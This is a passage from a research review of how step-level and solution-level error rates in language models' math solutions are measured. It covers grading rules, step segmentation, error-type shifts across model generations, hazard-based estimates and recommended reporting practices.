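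Results from model judges suggest that a majority vote can miss real errors. When Wang and colleagues counted a step as wrong only if a majority of the models on a panel flagged it, they caught 38% to 63% of the wrong steps, because the models seldom flagged the same ones. Of the steps flagged by a majority, 86% to 93% were wrong according to the annotators. Counting every step that any model flagged worked much better overall, and beat debate in two of the six panels. People may behave differently, but requiring them to agree on the exact step carries the same risk.

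Keeping every label has drawbacks too. It preserves careless answers along with reasonable ones, and it requires several independent gradings of each solution. *Hard2Verify* reports 90 minutes for one grading, so three would take four and a half hours before any review. A less time-consuming compromise is to have several people independently grade a random sample, publish all the labels they gave before any discussion, and adjudicate the rest of the dataset as usual.

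## How the mix of error types differs across generations of models

There is fair evidence that newer language models make fewer arithmetic slips. The evidence that logical gaps have become a larger share of the remaining errors is weaker, because most studies that report gaps looked at proofs, which involve little arithmetic. On problems that ask for a number, arithmetic slips are still the most common error for some 2026 models.

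### From GPT-3.5 to o1-mini

In *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared older and newer models directly. They had 15 models solve each problem ten times, with problems ranging from elementary school to college level. This produced 304,865 solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4o described the errors in each one, and a program sorted the descriptions into 39 groups by meaning.

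Misunderstandings of the problem made up 11.93% of the errors by GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the OpenAI models, and 4.83% of those by o1-mini, the newest. Algebraic errors declined similarly. Failure to analyse boundary conditions accounted for none of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors but 2.33% of GPT-4o's. Sun and colleagues conclude that errors shift from basic computation to more sophisticated reasoning as models advance.

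The published counts give a fuller picture. They imply that GPT-3.5-turbo made about 91,400 errors in total and o1-mini about 35,200.

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | o1-mini | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem | 10,907 (12%) | 1,699 (5%) | −84% |
| All other errors | About 80,500 (88%) | About 33,500 (95%) | −58% |

The share of the other errors rose by seven percentage points while their number fell by more than half.

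Boundary errors started at zero, so the decline of other types can't by itself explain their growth. But a solution that misreads the question may never reach the boundary case, so a weaker model has fewer chances to make this mistake. GPT-4o may also have described only the cruder faults in the older model's work.

Model size had a similar effect within one generation. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 made 127,696 errors and the 405-billion-parameter version made 65,401, while the share of misunderstandings fell from 13.56% to 8.58%. Differences between an old small model and a new large one therefore can't be attributed to age alone.

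The main weakness of this comparison is that the error labels are unreliable. When Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a fixed list of nine error types, it chose the right type only 36% of the time. With types derived from the groups, its accuracy was 83%, so about one label in six was still wrong.

### Reasoning models of 2025

In DeltaBench, He and colleagues had people label the errors in long reasoning traces. In mathematics, 25.3% of the errors were reasoning errors, 15.7% were misunderstandings and 15.4% were calculation errors. Across all subjects, including programming and science, calculation errors made up 3.1% of DeepSeek-R1's errors and 17.9% of QwQ-32B-Preview's. These two models are close in age, so the gap of almost 15 points shows how much models of the same period can differ, rather than a difference between generations.

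For *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov and colleagues had experts grade olympiad proofs written by models. The first failure in a proof was most often flawed logic. The models used unjustified steps, gave incorrect reasons or misinterpreted what they had already shown, and they often treated essential steps as trivial. Most of them handled algebra and arithmetic well.

DeepSeek-R1 was the exception and made noticeably more algebraic and arithmetic errors than the others. An updated version from May 2025 made no critical computational mistakes and scored 12.6 points out of 42, up from 2.0. This is the best human-graded evidence that computational mistakes become rarer in newer models, because both versions attempted the same six problems and the same team graded them using the same four error categories.

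The comparison is still small, with only 24 attempts per version, and the scores imply that at least 17 of the updated version's attempts were flawed. Even if those attempts were independent, finding no computational mistakes among 17 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 16% (at 95% confidence). The updated version also came out after the problems were public, and the graders could sometimes recognize its solutions.

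DeepSeek-R1 appears to make unusually few calculation errors in DeltaBench but unusually many in *Proof or Bluff*, probably because the two studies measured different things. DeltaBench covers traces in several subjects, while *Proof or Bluff* graded only the final write-ups of olympiad proofs. The studies also compared DeepSeek-R1 with different sets of models.

### Models of 2026

Recent papers sometimes study older models. Yoshida and colleagues, for example, published a classification in September 2026 that covers only Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. Logical errors made up 36% of their labels, misunderstandings 29% and calculation errors 21%.

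*IMProofBench* (2025) uses research-level proof problems and now includes results for 2026 models. The mathematicians who wrote the problems classify the errors. Logical errors are the most common type. Claude Opus 4.6 made them in 40% of its responses, while every other type stayed well below 20% for all the models. These are rates per response, so a fall in one type doesn't by itself raise the rate of another.

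Experts who graded university-level proofs for *QEDBENCH* (2026) found a similar weakness in models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models did almost perfectly on problems that can be solved by a standard procedure. On other problems, many of their proofs had a sound structure but contained a few subtle, fatal gaps.

In *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*, Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3.5 on 34 proofs from robotics papers. Each proof has to show that a route-planning algorithm's result is always within a certain factor of the best possible route. Without extra knowledge, the models' most frequent error was an unsupported inference, with 160 of about 514 labels (31%). No error category covers arithmetic slips. The closest are skipped computations (26 labels) and inequalities that point the wrong way (17).

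*ComBench* (2026) assigns one main error to each flawed proof in olympiad combinatorics. For GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models combined, the most common was a missing core mechanism, at 41.2%, followed by proving the wrong claim, at 20.0%. Arithmetic has no separate category, so any arithmetic slips must be among the "other mathematical errors", which account for 2.4%.

The results are very different for engineering problems with numerical answers. In *EngTrace* (2025), which also includes newer models, three experts classified 137 wrong answers. Calculation errors were the majority for GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and Claude Sonnet 5, and the largest group for gpt-oss-20b. The experts chose the first of six ordered categories that applied. Calculation came last, so they chose it only when they found no hallucination, wrong setup or other conceptual error. This makes the result more convincing,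 as does the experts' close agreement (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.91).

| Source | Models | Task | Most common error | Calculation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Competition problems with short answers | Logical (36% of labels) | 21% of labels |
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Long traces in mathematics | Reasoning (25%) | 15% |
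| Petrov and colleagues | Eleven models, mostly of early 2025 | Olympiad proofs | Flawed logic | Uncommon except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, Qwen3.5 | Path-planning proofs | Unsupported inference (31% of labels) | No category |
| *ComBench* | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others | Olympiad combinatorics proofs | Missing core mechanism (41%) | At most 2.4% |
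| *IMProofBench* | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and others | Research-level proofs | Logical | Well below 20% of responses, if recorded |
| *EngTrace* | GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B, Claude Sonnet 5, gpt-oss-20b | Engineering problems with numerical answers | Calculation | Majority for three of the four models |

In this table, the frequency of calculation errors depends more on the task than on the age of the model. They are common in problems with numerical answers and uncommon in proofs, including proofs by models from early 2025.

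The strongest models may make too few errors to classify. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers five models' attempts at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, under a standard that gives no credit if any essential step is unproved. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems with both of the agent systems in the main comparison, so those proofs can't show which mistakes it makes on harder problems.

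### How a share can double while the rate stays the same

Suppose an older and a newer model each write 100 solutions to the same problems, and a grader records every mistake.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation errors | 50 | 10 |
| Misreadings | 20 | 10 |
| Logical gaps | 30 | 30 |
| All errors | 100 | 50 |
| Logical gaps as a share of errors | 30% | 60% |
| Logical gaps per solution | 0.3 | 0.3 |

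The share of logical gaps doubles, although the newer model leaves exactly as many gaps as the older one. If g is the number of gaps per solution and r is the number of all other errors per solution, the share is

g / (g + r).

It rises whenever r falls proportionally faster than g, even if g is falling too.

This happened in the path-planning study. When Yang and colleagues added useful lemmas and the correct cost ratio to the prompt, the number of unsupported inferences fell from 160 to 129. But the total number of error labels fell faster, from about 514 to 351, so the share of unsupported inferences rose from 31% to 37%. (The published totals differ slightly from the sums of the categories, which are used here.)

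Reporting errors per solution avoids this problem only if graders record every error. Suppose calculation errors always come before logical gaps, and the two occur independently. Half of the older model's solutions contain a calculation error, compared with 10% of the newer model's, and 30% of each model's solutions contain a gap. A grader who records only the first error will record a gap in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of the older model's solutions and 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of the newer model's. The recorded rate almost doubles because fewer of the newer model's gaps come after a calculation error. Petrov and colleagues recorded only first errors, so this effect may have affected their results.

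### Other reasons the mix can change

Researchers tend to give newer models harder problems, and difficulty alone can change how often each type of error occurs. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) made the numbers in its questions larger without changing the wording or the required reasoning, and logical errors became more frequent for every model tested except GPT-4o. For Gemma 2 2B, the rate rose by 14 percentage points when the numbers went from their original length to the millions. In *EngTrace*, conceptual errors were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones.

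The problem remains even when two models are tested on the same questions. A stronger model fails mostly on the hardest questions, while a weaker one also fails on easy ones, so the wrong answers being compared come from different sets of questions.

Studies of numerical answers usually start from solutions with a wrong result, so they miss gaps in the reasoning that leave the answer unchanged. Graders of proofs look for missing arguments, so they find more of these gaps. Switching from short-answer tests to proofs would therefore raise the share of errors recorded as gaps, even if the model stayed the same.

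Definitions can have an even larger effect. *ComBench* classifies 4.9% of errors as unjustified leaps, but the share rises to 46% when combined with its separate category for proofs that lack their core mechanism, which also fail to justify their conclusions. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025) has separate categories for logical errors, incomplete reasoning and rushed conclusions, all of which another study might call gaps. *DeduCE* (2025) found more calculation errors than logical ones, but its calculation category also includes errors that spread from an earlier step.

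"Logical gap" can also be a convenient category for unclear cases. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes it as its widest category and hard to define, covering many kinds of unjustified claim. Gaps make up 35% of the entries in its test set, but these errors were planted, so the figure doesn't show how often gaps occur naturally.

Model judges also bias the results if they detect some types of error more reliably than others. When Petrov and colleagues tried automatic grading, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 often gave points for unjustified reasoning, inflating scores by a factor of up to 22, so judges like these would undercount gaps in justification. A third judge, o4-mini, was closer to the human scores but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, which would distort a comparison between developers.

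Newer model judges can still miss serious faults. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42. Two model-based evaluations gave credit for its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each only one point.

Other checks have gone better. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), olympiad medallists and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 48 of 50 cases on whether a proof solved the problem. This agreement supports using the model to count solved problems, but it doesn't show that the model could tell a misapplied theorem from a logical gap.

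### A comparison that would settle the question

To find out how errors change between generations, researchers need to give older and newer models the same problems and have the same people grade the solutions using the same categories. Sun and colleagues kept the problems and the labelling method constant, but they used a model to assign the labels and counted only wrong answers. The same people graded solutions from both versions of DeepSeek-R1, but there were too few attempts.

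The problems should ask for both numerical answers and proofs, cover several levels of difficulty, and be newer than every model's training data. The set needs easy problems because an older model may not get far enough into a hard one to make a subtle mistake, and hard problems because a newer model may make no mistakes on the easy ones. All the models should get the same instructions about how much to justify, and each generation should include models of different sizes so that the effect of size can be separated from the effect of age.

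Graders should see the solutions in random order, without the models' names. They should check solutions with right answers as well as those with wrong ones, and mark every native error but not count inherited errors. A second person should independently grade a sample.

The main result should be the number of each type of error per solution, compared across models problem by problem. If calculation errors per solution fell while logical gaps stayed level, gaps would make up a larger share of the errors even though the newer models were no worse at justifying their steps.

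The time needed for grading may explain why nobody seems to have done this. Suppose the share of solutions with a calculation error fell from 30% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 290 solutions from each model. Annotating 200 solutions for *Hard2Verify* took more than 500 hours including review, or about 2.5 hours each. At that rate, 290 solutions would take about 725 hours per model. Comparing the models on the same problems could reduce the number needed. The solutions in *Hard2Verify* could also be a starting point, because three models attempted the same 80 problems and people have already marked the wrong steps. Researchers would still have to add solutions by older and newer models and classify the errors.

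## How these choices change the measured error rate

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of steps or solutions. The marking rule determines the number of errors, and the way the text is divided determines the number of steps. For example, the attempt at the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000 has one mistake, the false factorisation in step 2, and steps 14 and 15 build on it. The solution therefore has one error, or three if the rule also marks steps that build on an earlier mistake.

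### One solution under several rules

The table shows that attempt's step error rate under three divisions of the text: the model's original sixteen steps, seventeen steps with the two equalities in step 2 on separate lines, and four blocks (steps 0–2, 3–7, 8–12 and 13–15). These are hand calculations, not published figures.

| What counts as wrong | Sixteen steps | Seventeen steps | Four blocks |
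|---|---|---|---|
| Native errors only | 1 of 16 (6.25%) | 1 of 17 (5.9%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Native and inherited errors | 3 of 16 (18.75%) | 4 of 17 (23.5%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Every step from the first error on | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 15 of 17 (88.2%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| The first error, with no labels after it | 1 of 3 (33.3%) | 1 of 3 (33.3%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| The same, with neutral steps as negative | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |

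The 87.5% includes 11 true steps unrelated to the mistake. Annotators can end up with this rule by default. In the annotation tool described in Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the annotator clicks the first wrong step, and the tool marks that step and all later ones as incorrect. Rating the steps separately requires changing a setting. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* instead labels prefixes, meaning the solution up to a given step. With those labels, the count of 14 is right, because 14 of the attempt's 16 prefixes contain an error.

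*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) keeps labels only up to and including the first error, so each flawed solution contributes one negative label. For the greatest common factor attempt, this leaves three labels, one of them negative. The attempt's published record in *PRM800K* also contains ratings of four alternatives to step 2 that never became part of the solution, so counting every label in the record gives two negatives among seven, or 28.6%.

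Splitting step 2 slightly lowers the rate of native errors, because it adds a step without adding a mistake. It raises the rate that includes inherited errors, because the new line inherits the false factorisation. Merging the steps into four blocks multiplies the native rate by four. A model could also lower its step error rate without improving the mathematics, by adding true restatements. Sixteen more in this attempt would lower the native rate from 6.25% to 3.1%.

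The solution error rate avoids most of these problems, since the attempt counts as flawed under every rule and every division in the table.

### From step errors to flawed solutions

A single wrong step makes a solution flawed. Guo and colleagues write this rule as a product of step scores, with 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one.

If each of the n steps in a solution is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then

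P(flawless) = (1 − p)ⁿ,

and the solution error rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, 23% of five-step solutions are flawed, 40% of ten-step solutions and 64% of twenty-step solutions. Even a small step error rate therefore produces many flawed solutions if the solutions are long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which studies models that carry out long tasks, calculates that if each step is right 99% of the time, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps. The paper presents this only as a baseline, because real errors are not independent.

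The formula assumes that step errors are independent, and it can be far off when they aren't. In *Hard2Verify*, annotators marked 780 of 1,860 steps (41.9%) as wrong, and the 200 solutions average 9.3 steps. If the errors were independent, only one or two solutions would have no wrong steps, but 42 have none, so the solution error rate is 79%.

Much of the difference probably comes from counting inherited errors, because one early mistake can produce a long run of wrong steps. The 158 flawed solutions contain an average of 4.9 wrong steps each, and the other 42 contain none. If each step independently had about a 15% chance of introducing a new mistake, we would expect about the same number of flawless solutions.

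Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no errors. *Hard2Verify* describes this as a failure to string correct steps together. But if a solution had ten independent steps, each with a 50% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about once in 1,000 solutions, far less often than 4 in 72. If each step instead had a 25% chance of introducing a new mistake, about four of the 72 solutions would have no errors, and the remaining wrong steps could be ones that relied on earlier mistakes.

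The measured gap between models can also depend on whether we count correct steps or flawless solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest shares of correct steps, but GPT-5's lead over Gemini was wider when counting flawless solutions.

Differences in difficulty also break the assumption of independence. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a 1% chance of error per step, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. If every problem had the average rate of 10.5%, 33% of ten-step solutions would be flawless. The true figure is 51%, because 90% of the easy solutions and 11% of the hard ones are flawless.

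One error can also make the next more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which studies reasoning that requires a model to track a changing state, reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. This nearly threefold difference has little effect on the overall error rate because wrong steps are rare here. If only the previous step affects the next, the overall rate is about 3.3%.

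### First errors as a rate per step reached

A formula that doesn't assume independence uses the hazard from survival analysis, which studies how long events take to happen. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival analysis to agents that can end a 20-step episode at any point by making a claim. The hazard at step t is the chance that an agent makes its claim at t, given that it hasn't made one before. An agent that never makes a claim is "right-censored" at step 20, meaning that the observation ended before the event happened.

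In a written solution, the event is the first error. The hazard h(t) is the chance that step t is wrong, given that all the steps before it are correct. A flawless solution is censored at its last step, so it adds steps to the calculation but no error. The chance that a solution of n steps is flawless is then

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)),

however strongly the errors after the first one depend on it.

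To estimate the average hazard, a researcher divides the number of first errors by the number of steps graders reach before stopping, including the wrong step. Labels that stop at the first error therefore give a useful estimate of the hazard, but they don't measure the share of all written steps that are wrong. The next table shows what happens if the hazard is 5% at every step.

| Calculation | Ten-step solutions | Thirty-step solutions |
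|---|---|---|
| First errors divided by steps reached | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| First errors divided by all steps | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| Steps from the first error on, divided by all steps | 23.8% | 50.3% |
| Flawed solutions divided by all solutions | 40% | 79% |

Only the rate per step reached is the same for both lengths. Dividing first errors by all the steps lowers the measured rate for longer solutions, because the steps after a first error count in the denominator but can't contain another first error. Counting every step after the first error as wrong raises the measured rate for longer solutions.

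In *Hard2Verify*, at least 622 wrong steps come after a solution's first error. Graders who stopped at the first error would have read at most 1,238 steps and found 158 errors, a rate of at least 12.8% per step reached. The share of all steps marked wrong is more than three times that minimum.

A single average can hide how the risk of a first error changes over the course of a solution. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) used survival analysis on reasoning by 14 models and found that first errors were most common in steps 3 to 5. *ProJudge* (2025), a benchmark that covers several school and science subjects, found that errors peaked in steps 0 to 3.

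If a solution that has been correct so far had the same chance of an error at every step, first errors would be most common at step 1, because every solution reaches it. A peak at steps 3 to 5 therefore suggests that this chance rises at first, perhaps because many solutions open by restating the problem. The decline after the peak is weaker evidence that the chance then falls, since fewer solutions get that far without an error and some have already ended. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* cites the peak to support the view that early errors are the main cause of failure, and penalises them most heavily. The positions of first errors alone don't establish this, because they don't show how much damage an early error does compared with a late one.

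The average hazard is also harder to interpret if solution length is related to problem difficulty. The later steps in a pooled sample may then come mostly from harder problems, and the hazard can seem to rise with length even if it is constant within each solution. In *ProcessBench*, flawed solutions are slightly longer than flawless ones in every problem set.

For long reasoning traces, the solution error rate also depends on whether a repaired mistake counts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a process in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has, at each step, a 5% chance of causing failure and a 25% chance of being corrected. After 100 steps, the error rate is about 95% if any mistake counts, but about 40% if only failures and uncorrected errors do. These figures come from a model with chosen values, not from measurements, but they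 show why an error rate for traces needs a rule about repairs.

### Faulty steps behind right answers

Zheng and colleagues report the best-known figures on wrong steps in solutions with right answers. The table compares these figures with the share of all *ProcessBench* solutions that contain a wrong step.

| Problem set | Flawed, among solutions with a right answer | Flawed, among all solutions |
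|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 207 of 400 (51.8%) |
| MATH | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 594 of 1,000 (59.4%) |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 661 of 1,000 (66.1%) |
| Omni-MATH | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 759 of 1,000 (75.9%) |

The shares in the last column are not estimates of how often models make mistakes. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, and every wrong-answer solution they kept contains an error, so the share could not be below 50%. For ordinary use, the solution error rate is

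(1 − a) + a·f,

where a is the share of right answers and f is the share of right-answer solutions with a wrong step. A model that answered 90% of MATH problems correctly, with the same f of 18.8%, would have an error rate of 10% + 0.9 × 18.8% = 26.9%, less than half of the 59.4% in the benchmark.

The share of flawed solutions among those with right answers is more informative. It rises with difficulty, and longer solutions explain little of the rise. Flawless solutions average 5.1 steps for GSM8K and 7.4 for Omni-MATH. If errors are independent, the chance of error per step at those lengths is about 0.7% for GSM8K and 9.4% for Omni-MATH. At a constant 0.7% per step, the extra length would have raised the share of flawed solutions only from 3.5% to about 5%.

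The choice of models probably doesn't explain the rise either. Zheng and colleagues left four of the less accurate models out of the two hardest sets, which should have lowered the rates there if it had any effect. They also found that no model had a notably higher rate than the others and that every model had a higher rate on harder problems. But they balanced the sample to avoid taking too many solutions from the strongest or weakest models, so each percentage is an average over a chosen mix of models. A code error also left two large models, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, out of the MATH set.

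The solutions discarded because annotators couldn't agree on them are a bigger source of uncertainty. They made up about 30% of all the solutions graded. If that share also applied to right-answer solutions from Omni-MATH, annotators would have graded about 714 to get the 500 in the benchmark. The true share with a wrong step would then lie between 36%, if all the discarded solutions were flawless, and 66%, if all were flawed. It is probably above the measured 51.8%, because annotators found it harder to agree on flawed solutions than on flawless ones.

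Mistakes in grading the final answers could push the figure the other way. A language model compared each answer with the reference, and if it accepted a wrong one, the solution would count as having a right answer and a faulty step. Such mistakes are most likely on problems whose answers a program can't easily check. According to *Hard2Verify*, 10.3% of *ProcessBench* is open-ended, all of it from Omni-MATH. That would be about 350 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions.

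*Hard2Verify* also includes only 200 of the 240 solutions that its three models wrote, and 79% of those 200 contain errors. Across all 240, the solution error rate would be between 65.8%, if none of the 40 missing solutions were flawed, and 82.5%, if all of them were.

### One dataset counted in two ways

The most direct evidence on inherited errors comes from PERL, in which Mukherjee and colleagues kept them separate from native ones. Its 3,639 labelled steps give two error rates:

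- With native errors only, the step error rate is 764 / 3,639 = 21.0%.
- With inherited errors included, it is 1,505 / 3,639 = 41.4%.

Including inherited errors almost doubles the rate, though the 21.0% is less certain, given the ambiguous instructions to the labelling model.

PERL's 41.4% is also almost the same as the 41.9% in *Hard2Verify*, but this doesn't mean that the models reason equally well. PERL's solutions come from a small Llama model and some contain planted errors, while *Hard2Verify* has leading models' answers to olympiad-level problems.

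A strict marking rule may add few inherited errors on one dataset and many on another. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that early errors in a model's reasoning propagated in 33.5% of cases and late ones in 22.5%. In the other cases, the model bypassed the error or corrected itself. The type of task mattered more than the error's position. Among late errors with three or four steps left, 4.8% propagated on GSM8K and 38.1% on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

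Researchers also differ in how they treat the neutral steps in PRM800K. Zheng and colleagues counted them as positive, but *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) uses three labels, for mathematical accuracy, consistency and "step correctness". The third requires a step to be error-free and make the best contribution to the solution. The paper interprets neutral steps as error-free but not optimal, so the first two steps of the greatest common factor attempt would lack "step correctness" even though they contain no mistake. Such choices can matter a lot, as the gap of almost ten points in VisualProcessBench showed.

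The clearest figures on the effect of step boundaries come from *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), though its own question was whether changes in a model's uncertainty during its reasoning can predict a right answer. It divided the same outputs at blank lines, with a limit of eight units, and again at every line break. The median number of units was 2 with blank lines and 8 with line breaks for a Mistral model, and 7 and 25 for the study's main model. If a solution of median length had one native error, the step error rate would be 50% with blank lines and 12.5% with line breaks for Mistral, and 14.3% and 4% for the main model. The limit also put everything after the seventh blank line into one unit, so a mistake near the end of a long solution could share a label with many correct lines.

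Yang and colleagues labeled steps with two completers, and the labels matched for 79% of steps. The two step error rates could therefore differ by at most 21 percentage points, and they would be equal if the disagreements cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues found 40% agreement on error location between sampling and a model judge. That figure is less useful for bounding the difference in solution error rates, because two methods can mark different steps as wrong and still count the same solution as flawed.

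The number of human annotators who must agree on an error before it counts can matter even more. The lowest error rate Uesato and colleagues reported nearly quadrupled when one annotator was enough.

Most of these calculations recount existing labels, so they can't show whether annotators would grade differently if they knew the rule in advance. For example, an annotator who knows that inherited errors won't count might look harder for new mistakes in later steps. To test this, researchers would need to give comparable groups of annotators the same solutions with different instructions.

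### What a published rate should state

Two error rates are comparable only if the solutions, the steps and the marking rules are comparable. A report that gives an error rate should therefore state:

- **The source of the solutions.** This includes the models, the problems, the prompt and the share of right answers. If researchers selected solutions by their answers or by a PRM's score, they should say so, because the selection can set the rate before anyone grades a step.
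- **The division into steps.** The average number of steps per solution is essential. Researchers should also publish the divided text, since, as Wang and colleagues point out, a language model may divide the same trace differently the next time.
- **What counts as an error.** The report should cover neutral steps, inherited errors, missing justifications and repaired mistakes. It should also name any type of error that the grader ignores. Guo and colleagues, for example, left calculation errors out of the prompt for their automatic verifier because other tools can often catch them.
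- **Which steps have labels.** If grading stopped at the first error, the denominator should be the number of steps reached. The data should also distinguish a neutral step from one that nobody judged. In its two-label mode, Potato stores an unjudged step as 0, the value that PRM800K uses for neutral.
- **How annotators reached the final labels.** The number of solutions they discarded belongs here, if possible with separate figures for right and wrong answers.
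- **How the average was taken.** Suppose a second solution has two steps and one native error. Together with the greatest common factor attempt, it gives a pooled rate of 2 wrong steps out of 18, or 11%. The average of the two solutions' own rates is 28%.

The solution error rate and the number of native errors per solution are better main measures for comparing models than the step error rate, because neither falls when a model adds trivial steps. Both still depend on how difficult the problems are, so a comparison should give every model the same problems.

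Publishing the raw counts would let readers apply a different rule. For the greatest common factor attempt, the counts are one flawed solution, sixteen steps, three steps reached, one native error, two inherited errors and two neutral labels before the first error. Readers can calculate every rate in the sixteen-step column of the first table from these six numbers.
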